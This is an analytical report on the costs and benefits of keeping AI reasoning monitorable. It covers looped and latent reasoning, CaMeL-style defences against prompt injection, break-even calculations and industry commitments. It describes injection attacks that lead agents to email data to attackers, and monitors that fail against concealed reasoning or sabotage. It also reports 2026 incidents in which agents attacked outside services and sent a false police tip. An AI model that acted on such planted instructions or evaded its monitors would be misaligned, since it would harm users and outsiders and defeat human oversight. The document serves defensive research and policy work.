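Companies could protect trade secrets by reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, such as "1.5 times the depth of Gemma 3", which gives competitors little to copy. The verifier could also help protect them by relying on interviews and whistleblowers instead of inspecting the architecture. But interviews are weaker evidence, since the people interviewed may not know, for instance, how many times a looped model repeats its layers in practice. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have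 to reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it.

Measuring depth can miss agents that pass internal states to one another, so companies would ideally also disclose whether their agents do this or store shared memories as internal states. Another option, which requires no information about the architecture, is to compare a model's gain in capability without written reasoning (no-CoT) with its gain in overall capability. Suppose earlier models gained about one point without written reasoning for every two points overall. If a new architecture adds six points without written reasoning and only four overall, it has probably moved reasoning out of the text.

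Redwood also wants outside experts to review the companies' evidence on monitorability about every six months, and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. The experts would see unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design can be safely monitored, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose how much of its research goes into such designs, so that outsiders could object before a product depends on one.

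Companies are free to ignore all of this, but the EU could make part of it compulsory. Signatories to its code already have to tell the AI Office when a model's reasoning becomes less legible, and the office could ask them to include a verified depth figure, though only for the models the code covers.

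## What it costs to keep a system easy to evaluate

Keeping a system easy to evaluate may reduce its accuracy, add delay, or require more computing or engineering work. Most studies measure only one or two of these effects, and a design that loses little accuracy may still keep users waiting.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The monitorability tax that OpenAI described in December 2025 comes from a comparison of models of different sizes. OpenAI trained models with pretraining budgets that varied by a factor of 100, then used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on three ability tests. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier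 to monitor.

Matching the larger model this way takes more computing. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a reply of T tokens from a model with N parameters takes about

C ≈ 2NT

operations. Suppose a company replaces a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens with a model of 10 billion that needs 15,000. The computing rises from 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to 3 × 10¹⁴, or by half. The user also has to wait for 15,000 passes instead of 1,000, and each pass through the smaller model is unlikely to be 15 times as fast. OpenAI's comparison leaves out this delay.

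The company could instead use the extra computing to let the larger model reason for longer. The smaller model is far easier to monitor than the larger model used this way, but slightly less capable, and OpenAI calls this lost capability a monitorability tax too. The size of this tax depends on which two models a developer compares and how long each one reasons, so no single percentage describes it. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model didn't fit the pattern. The tests of ability resembled the training tasks, so a small model might lose more capability on unfamiliar work.

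Monitors also need computing power. OpenAI found that extra reasoning time improved a monitor's verdicts more when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought, so a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable gets more from each dollar it spends on monitoring.

### Training models to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its work easier to check. They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. People working under time pressure also found these solutions easier to check, but the model was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer. Today's models solve such problems easily, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

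When Anwar and colleagues later rewarded informative reasoning, accuracy fell with one prompt but not with another. The loss of accuracy may therefore depend on details of the set-up that a developer could adjust.

Training a model to make its reasoning more informative also takes computing power. *Learning to Be Monitored* compares three ways of doing this. Having the model imitate prepared examples takes the least computing, so the researchers could make four passes through that data. They limited reinforcement learning and a form of distillation to one pass each, because the model has to keep writing new reasoning for a judge or teacher to process. The judge used in reinforcement learning had 122 billion parameters, while the models in training had 4 to 24 billion.

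Even finding out whether a model is monitorable can be expensive. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) took about 5,000 hours on specialised AI chips, equivalent to running one chip for seven months. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a small outside evaluator might not be able to.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Some designs give up flexibility so that people can know in advance what an agent can do. The best-studied is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

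CaMeL uses two language models. The first sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data, and writes a complete program for the task. The second reads the untrusted data and returns values such as a summary or a date, but it can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check security rules before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and an attacker has planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The second model may write a bad summary, but the program has no step that sends an email, so the attack fails. An evaluator can also read the program to see every sequence of tool calls the agent could make, because data can only select among branches that the program already contains.

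The drawback is that the first model has to fix the program's steps before any tool has returned a result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traced most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to this. Sometimes only a tool's result shows that another step is needed, and by then the program can't add one.

The security rules also make the system complete fewer tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% and 71% of runs without the rules, but only 37.5% with them. These figures are imprecise because there were few tasks, but other designs show the same pattern. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that also plans first. Turning on its checks cut the share of tasks it completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because the checks rejected more than half of its plans. Even without the checks, only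 four of 949 attacks succeeded.

Some of this loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks an agent to read a bill from a file and pay it, untrusted text has to determine where the money goes, which a strict rule forbids.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but several later tests were less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the newer system SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw lets the agent see each result before choosing its next step, and it was slightly less secure. The designers of rival systems usually run these comparisons and adapt CaMeL to their own tests, so the results may understate how well CaMeL could perform with more careful tuning.

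Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, recovers much of the loss while keeping its rules always on. It first runs its program on artificial data, and the planning model can mark particular uses of untrusted data as acceptable before seeing that data. Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking runs, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked Randori to make a payment according to a file that the attacker had replaced. Each use marked as acceptable appears in the program, so an evaluator can find it, but someone still has to judge whether it is safe.

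### Whether stronger models lose less

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL in groups of agents and found that protecting each agent separately left a gap. In the job-applicant example, a coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner then treated the planted text as part of a trusted request and emailed the data to the attacker. The team's extension, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

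They measured the cost on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, without any security rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

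CaMeL lowered the score by an average of 21.6 points across all five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest. This suggests the drop shrinks as models get better at planning, but the trend is uneven, since Fable 5's score fell about four times as much as GPT-5.5's.

On a second set of tasks, which included attacks, multi-CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to zero. But no attack had succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL gave that model a guarantee but no measurable improvement in security. It also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 86.6% to 66.0%. The guarantee may still be valuable, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

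Performance drops more when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie banner covering the page. They report that large models keep up to 57% of their performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 within five attempts each, but only 31, or 28%, on the first.

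Under the same design, a small model, UI-TARS, solved 51 tasks in one attempt, down from 60 without protection. It appeared to improve only when the protected version was given three attempts, in which it solved 77. The protected version also relied on a much stronger model to write the plan.

### Computing, delay and engineering work

Estimates of CaMeL's computing cost vary with the task and the model:

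- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task, using GPT-4o.
- In *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per run and the unprotected agent 28,000, a ratio of 3.3.
- For computer use, Foerster and colleagues measured 1.88 times as many tokens with CaMeL, but 29.6 times as many with a related design that consults the planner again after every step.

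Users notice delay more than token use. In *ActGuard* (2026), CaMeL took 212 seconds per task, compared with 53.5 for the unprotected agent. It blocked every attack but completed none of the users' tasks under attack. The test involved changing situations, which a fixed plan handles poorly.

A secure design doesn't have to use more computing. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, fewer than the unprotected agent. It completed as many tasks as CaMeL, and none of the attacks on it succeeded. Three other defences completed 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points more tasks under attack but let through 214 to 676 attacks. So CapLite avoided CaMeL's extra computing, but not the loss of completed tasks.

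Engineering work is harder to measure. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it sees that output, so developers must first document the format of every tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job. Adapting the design to computer use took much more work. The average plan was 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for text-based tools, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Instructions on how to write such plans raised the small model's score from 11 to 35 of 60 tasks, with three attempts per task. Foerster and colleagues compare the effort to that of building earlier computer-use agents from scratch.

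### Written and latent reasoning

A developer who keeps a model's reasoning in text might give up the ability to compute the reasoning steps in parallel. During training, a network can process a whole written solution at once, but in use it has to produce the tokens one after another. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) compares a model that writes its reasoning with one that refines a set of latent steps together in two looped passes.

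| Measure | Written reasoning | Looped latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reasoning | 2.47 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Passes spent reasoning | 81.5 | 2 |
| Passes for the whole reply | 514.4 | 403.1 |
| Estimated operations for the whole reply | 1.7 trillion | 2.8 trillion |

The latent model reasoned about 40 times as fast as the model that reasoned in writing, but its whole reply took only 22% fewer passes because both models still had to write out the answer. The time saved would matter more for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before giving a short answer. The latent model also needed about 1.6 times as many operations, so written reasoning took less computing in this case.

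Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results favour latent reasoning slightly more. On arithmetic, the CODI design matched or nearly matched written reasoning with less than half the tokens. On the easier set of logic puzzles, GPT-2 reached 99.3% with 93 written tokens, while Coconut reached 99.0% with nine. These counts exclude training, and some latent models went through the training data more times than the models that reasoned in text.

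Neither study gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The results therefore don't show whether a developer would get better accuracy by using the computation that latent reasoning saves on a larger model, or by giving a model that writes its reasoning more time.

In theory, the gap could grow with the size of the problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof about checking whether two points in a network are connected. The number of latent steps needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem, while the number of written steps can grow with its square. A problem ten times as large would then take ten times as many latent steps but a hundred times as many written ones. The proof concerns what a neural network could do, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that their trained models hardly used their latent steps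 on puzzles of this kind.

### When evaluability costs nothing

Evaluators sometimes benefit from a feature that developers would want anyway. The main example is written reasoning, which about doubled Llama's accuracy on arithmetic in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments. The developer already pays for the extra tokens to get better answers, so the readable record costs the evaluator nothing.

A searchable index can improve a system's performance and make it easier to evaluate. On BrowseComp-Plus, it greatly raised GPT-4.1's score and let evaluators test the search separately. Keeping good records can also take very little time. The record-keeping software that Nian and colleagues tested added a negligible delay to each tool call.

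Ordinary training may sometimes improve monitorability as a side effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that this can happen in reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Monitorability also rose in the early stages of OpenAI's large training runs, but later models can still become harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Why these costs may change

Written reasoning adds no net cost only while it improves answers enough to justify its tokens. On the easier puzzles, Llama wrote 86 tokens and scored 99.6%, while a version that answered immediately scored 99.8%. A developer interested only in accuracy would have left the reasoning out. As models do more without a chain of thought, written reasoning will become unnecessary for accuracy on more tasks, and developers will increasingly have models write it only so that someone can monitor it.

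Developers that avoid looped layers could also give up more performance if their models reason in text than if they don't. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that one extra loop and written reasoning together improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains.

It is less clear how much that sacrifice would improve monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But when the researchers asked models to conceal what had influenced them, more loops made the models' reasoning less informative on three of eight tasks. The main experiments used models from a single family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading model.

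The penalty for making a system easy to evaluate can also shrink. CaMeL's should shrink if models keep getting better at planning, and CapLite and Randori show that new designs can reduce the penalty without better models. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing a network into specialised modules to keep dangerous abilities in known places. It estimates from similar designs that the lost capability would be equivalent to a few per cent of the model's cost. But the design may also need more parameters and carefully labelled training data, and nobody has yet built it at scale to measure the total penalty.

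## Whether developers should accept the cost

Measured losses from keeping a system easy to evaluate range from none to a large share of the tasks an agent could otherwise complete. Whether a developer should accept the loss depends on how much harm the extra visibility prevents.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer can build an agent with an opaque design, which succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks, or a visible one, which succeeds on 870. Each makes 10 harmful errors over the 1,000 tasks. A monitor catches 40% of the opaque design's errors and 85% of the visible design's, leaving an average of 6 and 1.5 uncaught, respectively.

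Let v be the value of a successful task and c the cost of an uncaught error. If caught errors and harmless failures cost nothing, the visible design is better when

870v − 1.5c > 900v − 6c,

which simplifies to c > 30v / 4.5, or about 6.7v. If a task is worth $10, the developer should choose the visible design once an uncaught error costs more than about $67 on average.

All these numbers are invented, and changing one of them can move the result a long way:

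| Change to the example | Break-even cost of an uncaught error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times the value of a task |
| Staff act on only 80% of the monitor's warnings | 8.3 times |
| The visible design needs extra computing worth 2% of a task | 11 times |
| The monitor catches 60% of the visible design's errors, not 85% | 15 times |
| The opaque design makes 5 harmful errors, not 10 | 20 times |
| Both designs make 1 harmful error, not 10 | 67 times |

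The opaque design could also be clearly better. If it made only 2.5 harmful errors, both designs would leave 1.5 uncaught, and a developer who chose the other design would give up 30 successes without reducing the number of uncaught errors. This possibility matters for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as both better behaved and harder to monitor than its predecessor.

### The numbers developers don't have

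A developer can measure the difference in success rates, though the published comparisons of written and latent reasoning didn't use the same computing power for both designs. The other inputs are much harder to estimate.

Harmful errors are rare in ordinary use, and the best-documented ones happened in hacking tests with some safeguards turned off. Detection rates come mostly from staged misbehaviour. Duzan and Stickland found that a monitor can catch far fewer influences on a model when nobody has instructed the model to act on them. A developer who relied on those rates could therefore badly overestimate how many harmful errors visibility would prevent.

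Even an accurate detection rate doesn't show how much harm a monitor stops. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again. It also warns that most of the risk may lie in cases where a model or an attacker is trying to avoid detection. A monitor's warning also has to be acted on to prevent harm. OpenAI's staff had an early warning before the Hugging Face attack, but the test continued.

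The average cost of an uncaught error may depend on events too rare to appear in any test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If one uncaught error in a billion caused $200 billion of damage, that alone would add $200 to the average cost of an uncaught error, three times the $67 break-even for a $10 task. No developer could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero by testing. So for agents that could cause a disaster, the calculation shows which assumptions matter, but developers still have to judge how likely the disaster is.

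### Harm to other people

A developer's own calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the developer has to pay for it. If the developer loses 4 times the value of a task from an uncaught error and other people lose 10 times that value, the developer chooses the opaque design because 4 is below the threshold of 6.7. The visible design is clearly better when everyone's losses are counted, because they total 14.

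The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by another company's agents. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other affected outsiders, including the software service RubyGems, which OpenAI agents attacked in May, and a police department that received a false tip from Anthropic's agents. A company shares in the harm when its reputation suffers, but only if someone traces the incident to it. A design that makes a system's behavior harder to see also makes incidents harder to trace, so it can reduce the developer's share of the harm while increasing the total.

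O'Keefe and Winter conclude that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. There is a good case for this, because a victim, an insurer or a court may need to know whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, pursued a goal of its own or followed an attacker's orders. A different party may be at fault in each case.

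The law can make a company pay for damage without establishing why its agent acted, so a trustworthy log of actions would be enough for compensation. Preventing the next incident is a separate problem, and readable reasoning can help with it. In the Hugging Face case, investigators learned from the reasoning text that better protection for the test's answers might not have stopped most of the agents. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep reliable action logs for every agent, and readable reasoning for agents whose motives could matter. It isn't a reason to refuse every small loss of visibility, because even adding ordinary layers lets a model do more computation without writing anything.

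### Weighing monitorability against other goals

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asks developers to consider monitorability together with capability and other safety results when they decide whether to train or deploy a model. A developer might reject a new architecture, or go back to an earlier saved version if monitorability falls during training. According to the paper, a developer might also reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if supervising a model's reasoning greatly improved its behaviour. The paper warns that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning text in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

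This flexibility makes sense because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows how much monitorability is enough. But a company under commercial pressure can weigh the evidence every time and always choose the more capable model. OpenAI did most of what the paper recommends when it released Astra. It measured the model's monitorability and published a detailed account of the decline. Outsiders still can't judge whether OpenAI weighed the evidence well, because they don't know what other designs it could have used or how much those would have reduced performance.

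The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, took a firmer position in a January 2026 issue brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps until interpretability methods provide similar insight. This puts the burden of proof on those who favor the new design, but lets developers drop the preference if researchers learn to read hidden states reliably.

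The phrase "all else equal" weakens the advice. Developers consider latent reasoning because they expect it to be faster, cheaper or more capable, so all else is seldom equal. In the calculation, the phrase means that both designs succeed equally often. The visible design is then better whenever errors do any harm, and developers don't need a rule to choose it. The brief gives one harder example, in which a developer turns down a slight gain in capability because it would make the reasoning much less legible. It doesn't say how large a gain would justify the loss, and it says other considerations may override its advice.

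### OpenAI's undefined limit

When OpenAI released Astra, it promised not to accept "further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, The Stack reported. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI didn't explain how it might define the limit.

Choosing a number too early has drawbacks, because the available measures are imperfect and a fixed score on one set of tests would encourage developers to train for those tests. The exception also allows other evidence, which OpenAI wants to develop. Its safety overview for Astra calls keeping reasoning text monitorable a core research goal but also says auditors need methods that don't depend on that text.

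Nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise that specifies no measure, threshold or starting point. The starting point matters because small losses can compound. If each new model could score 10% lower than its predecessor, the fifth could score as little as 59% (0.9⁵) of the original. A limit measured from one named model would prevent this gradual decline. OpenAI could set a provisional limit, state which tests it applies to and publish its reasons for any later change.

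### Whether looping is like adding layers

Some people see no reason to treat a small amount of looping as a special danger. Looping adds depth much as extra layers do, and developers have added layers for years without much protest. They think evaluators should worry about how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and OpenAI's depth figure suggests that Astra isn't unusually deep. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang's experiments on small looped models also give this view some support.

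Critics accept much of this but worry about future models. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, because other companies might copy and extend the technique. With looping, adding depth might only require changing a setting. *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 post on latent reasoning, questions whether the low depth is a real constraint on the design and notes that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's figure. It predicts that companies will move towards fully latent reasoning in small steps that each look reasonable.

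The comparison with extra layers seems right for Astra. But it supports a limit on total depth for looped and unlooped models alike, rather than no limit. Such a limit would let a developer loop a shallow network twice but not a hundred times.

### If reasoning text is failing anyway

A more fundamental objection is that developers would be making sacrifices to preserve something they will soon lose. OpenAI itself expects the decline to continue as models become more intelligent. Pachocki adds a cause that has little to do with architecture, which is that modern agents mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep training from affecting the reasoning.

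If this is right, a developer might do better to invest in methods for reading a model's internals, but those methods aren't yet good enough to rely on alone. *What is neuralese?* compares the choice to hiring someone for a high-stakes job. An employer could interview the candidate or rely on a research team that may one day decode intentions from brain scans. Interviews are imperfect, but few employers would drop them before the scans worked, and most would want to use both once they did.

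The decline may also be partly reversible, as Bakker and Anwar's extra training suggests. But that training restored models that the researchers had deliberately degraded, so the result doesn't show that it would work on Astra.

The visible design can be worth keeping even if its benefit is temporary. In the calculation, if the monitor's detection rate for the visible design falls from 85% to 60%, the break-even rises from 6.7 to 15 times the value of a task. That weakens the case for the visible design, but an agent that can break into companies' systems would still easily meet the higher threshold. Abandoning the visible design is also hard to reverse. A developer that keeps it can still adopt looping next year, but one that has already built its models and software around latent reasoning may have to repeat a training run to get readable text again.

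### Competition

A developer may agree with all this and still fear losing customers to one that doesn't. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer has a reason to stop doing so.

Suppose two companies earn the following profits, in invented units, from either keeping written reasoning or switching to a cheaper latent design:

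| Company's choice | Rival keeps written reasoning | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Keep written reasoning | 10 | 7 |
| Switch to latent reasoning | 12 | 9 |

Each developer earns 2 more by switching, whatever its rival does, so both switch. Each then earns 9 instead of 10, because neither has gained customers and both have more incidents to deal with.

This could change if companies gave up less by staying visible. If switching brought in 3 units less, the bottom row would be 9 and 6, and each company would keep written reasoning without any agreement. That is why Delaney and colleagues say the right policy depends on the size of the monitorability tax. A voluntary agreement might be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax would probably require laws, or an international agreement if foreign competitors could ignore those laws.

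Developers also have some selfish reasons to keep their models monitorable. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. A company that can't tell whether its agents are sabotaging its research has to supervise them closely or stop relying on them, and either would offset some of the savings from a latent design. But this self-interest protects the public only to the extent that the company's losses match the public's.

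### Limits on results or on designs

Companies that wanted a shared limit would have to decide what to limit. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate, sets out the main choice. It opens with a proposal based on results, in which companies would agree to use a model internally only if thorough tests showed that it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without their monitors catching it. The monitors could use reasoning text, internal states or anything else the company uses in practice. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

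This rule is appealing because people who disagree about reasoning text can all accept it. A model with latent reasoning passes if that reasoning turns out to be easy to decode, and a model that writes out plenty of reasoning fails if the text stops being informative.

A reply in the same debate argues for a limit on architecture instead. By the time a company can run the tests, it has spent heavily on the model and many employees want to release it. They would argue about whether the tests were fair, and the company would be tempted to make only a partial repair because retraining is so expensive. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour people already know to look for.

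The effect of a new design may also be small at first. Suppose the ability to reason without a written chain of thought grows by 20% per generation in ordinary models and by 50% in looped ones. After one generation, the looped model is only 25% ahead, and estimates of this ability are so imprecise that developers could easily miss a lead of that size. After four generations, the looped model is about 2.4 times as capable in this respect, and by then the company may depend on the design.

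The first writer answers that it is easier to stop a design once there is evidence against it. Evidence does make it easier to persuade people, but that doesn't solve the problem of evidence that arrives late. Combining both limits, as the reply suggests, seems better. A company can check a design against a cap on depth before training, using a measure like the one Sheffield and colleagues propose, and tests of the finished model can catch problems unrelated to depth. The cap would need regular review, since it might otherwise block a deep design that had proved easy to interpret.

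### Proposals and commitments since September 2026

The industry has moved towards shared standards, though mostly in general terms. In September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the body would test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed an essay in which Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an organisation like the one through which the American financial industry regulates itself.

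In October, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

OpenAI has made the most proposals that bear on monitorability:

- Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet to continue, with enforcement by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.
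- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.
- OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which would change over time.

Under the November proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on monitorability, and perplexity would help determine when a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. In a commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

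That is harsh, since a shared check on monitorability would be new. OpenAI also says it has already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. But a developer can increase a model's unwritten reasoning by looping its layers, without improving its perplexity. A threshold based on perplexity could therefore miss the change that led people to ask for a limit. Adding a depth figure would help detect it.

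Independent audits could make such promises credible, since even a sincere company may break one by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to training pressure more than once.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors are ready, arguing that companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An audit could then give official approval to a weak test, which is a good reason to publish evidence first. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning text is, how faithful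 it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text improves their performance. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. Auditors could check figures like these now, while researchers work out what score should count as safe.

### Frontier agents and search assistants

The answer depends on what a system can do and on where the evidence about it comes from. Consider a frontier agent that runs for days with access to a company's computers, and an assistant that answers questions from a fixed set of documents. Suppose that in both cases the opaque design succeeds on 30 more tasks in 1,000 and either design makes 10 harmful errors. These numbers are also invented:

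| | Frontier agent | Search assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught with the opaque design | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught with the visible design | 85% | 85% |
| Break-even, in multiples of a task's value | 6.7 | 60 |
| Value of a task | $200 | $0.50 |
| Break-even cost of an uncaught error | About $1,330 | $30 |

The assistant's written reasoning hardly affects the detection rate, because a checker can compare each answer with the cited document. Readable reasoning is therefore not worth its cost for an assistant that looks up museum opening times, where a mistake might cost someone a $10 bus trip. It may be worth its cost for the side-effects assistant, because a patient who doesn't know that a tablet causes dizziness could fall, and the average cost of such errors could well exceed $30.

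Even so, the company that runs the side-effects assistant should first pay for saved copies of the index, a log of each stage and a test of whether answers follow the leaflets. These features are cheap and provide the evidence that helps the company most. Readable reasoning would add less, since recalling a fact doesn't require reasoning.

For the frontier agent, a break-even of $1,330 is low compared with the cost of a break-in at another company. The agent's actions may also be hard to reverse, and a monitor often needs the reasoning to tell an honest failure from sabotage. Containment can stop some errors that the monitor misses, but it failed in the Hugging Face attack. The developer of such an agent should accept a moderate loss of performance to keep its reasoning readable, unless a latent design performs far better or researchers learn to decode latent reasoning reliably.

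The two cases are harder to separate in practice because the same model often serves both. The company with the search assistant rents its model from a developer, which chose the architecture and may also sell the model to customers who build autonomous agents. The developer could offer a latent model only for narrow, well-checked uses and keep a readable one for agents. It would then have to train and maintain both, and prevent customers from using the cheaper model for the riskier work. If it sells only one model, it should choose a design suited to the most dangerous use it allows.
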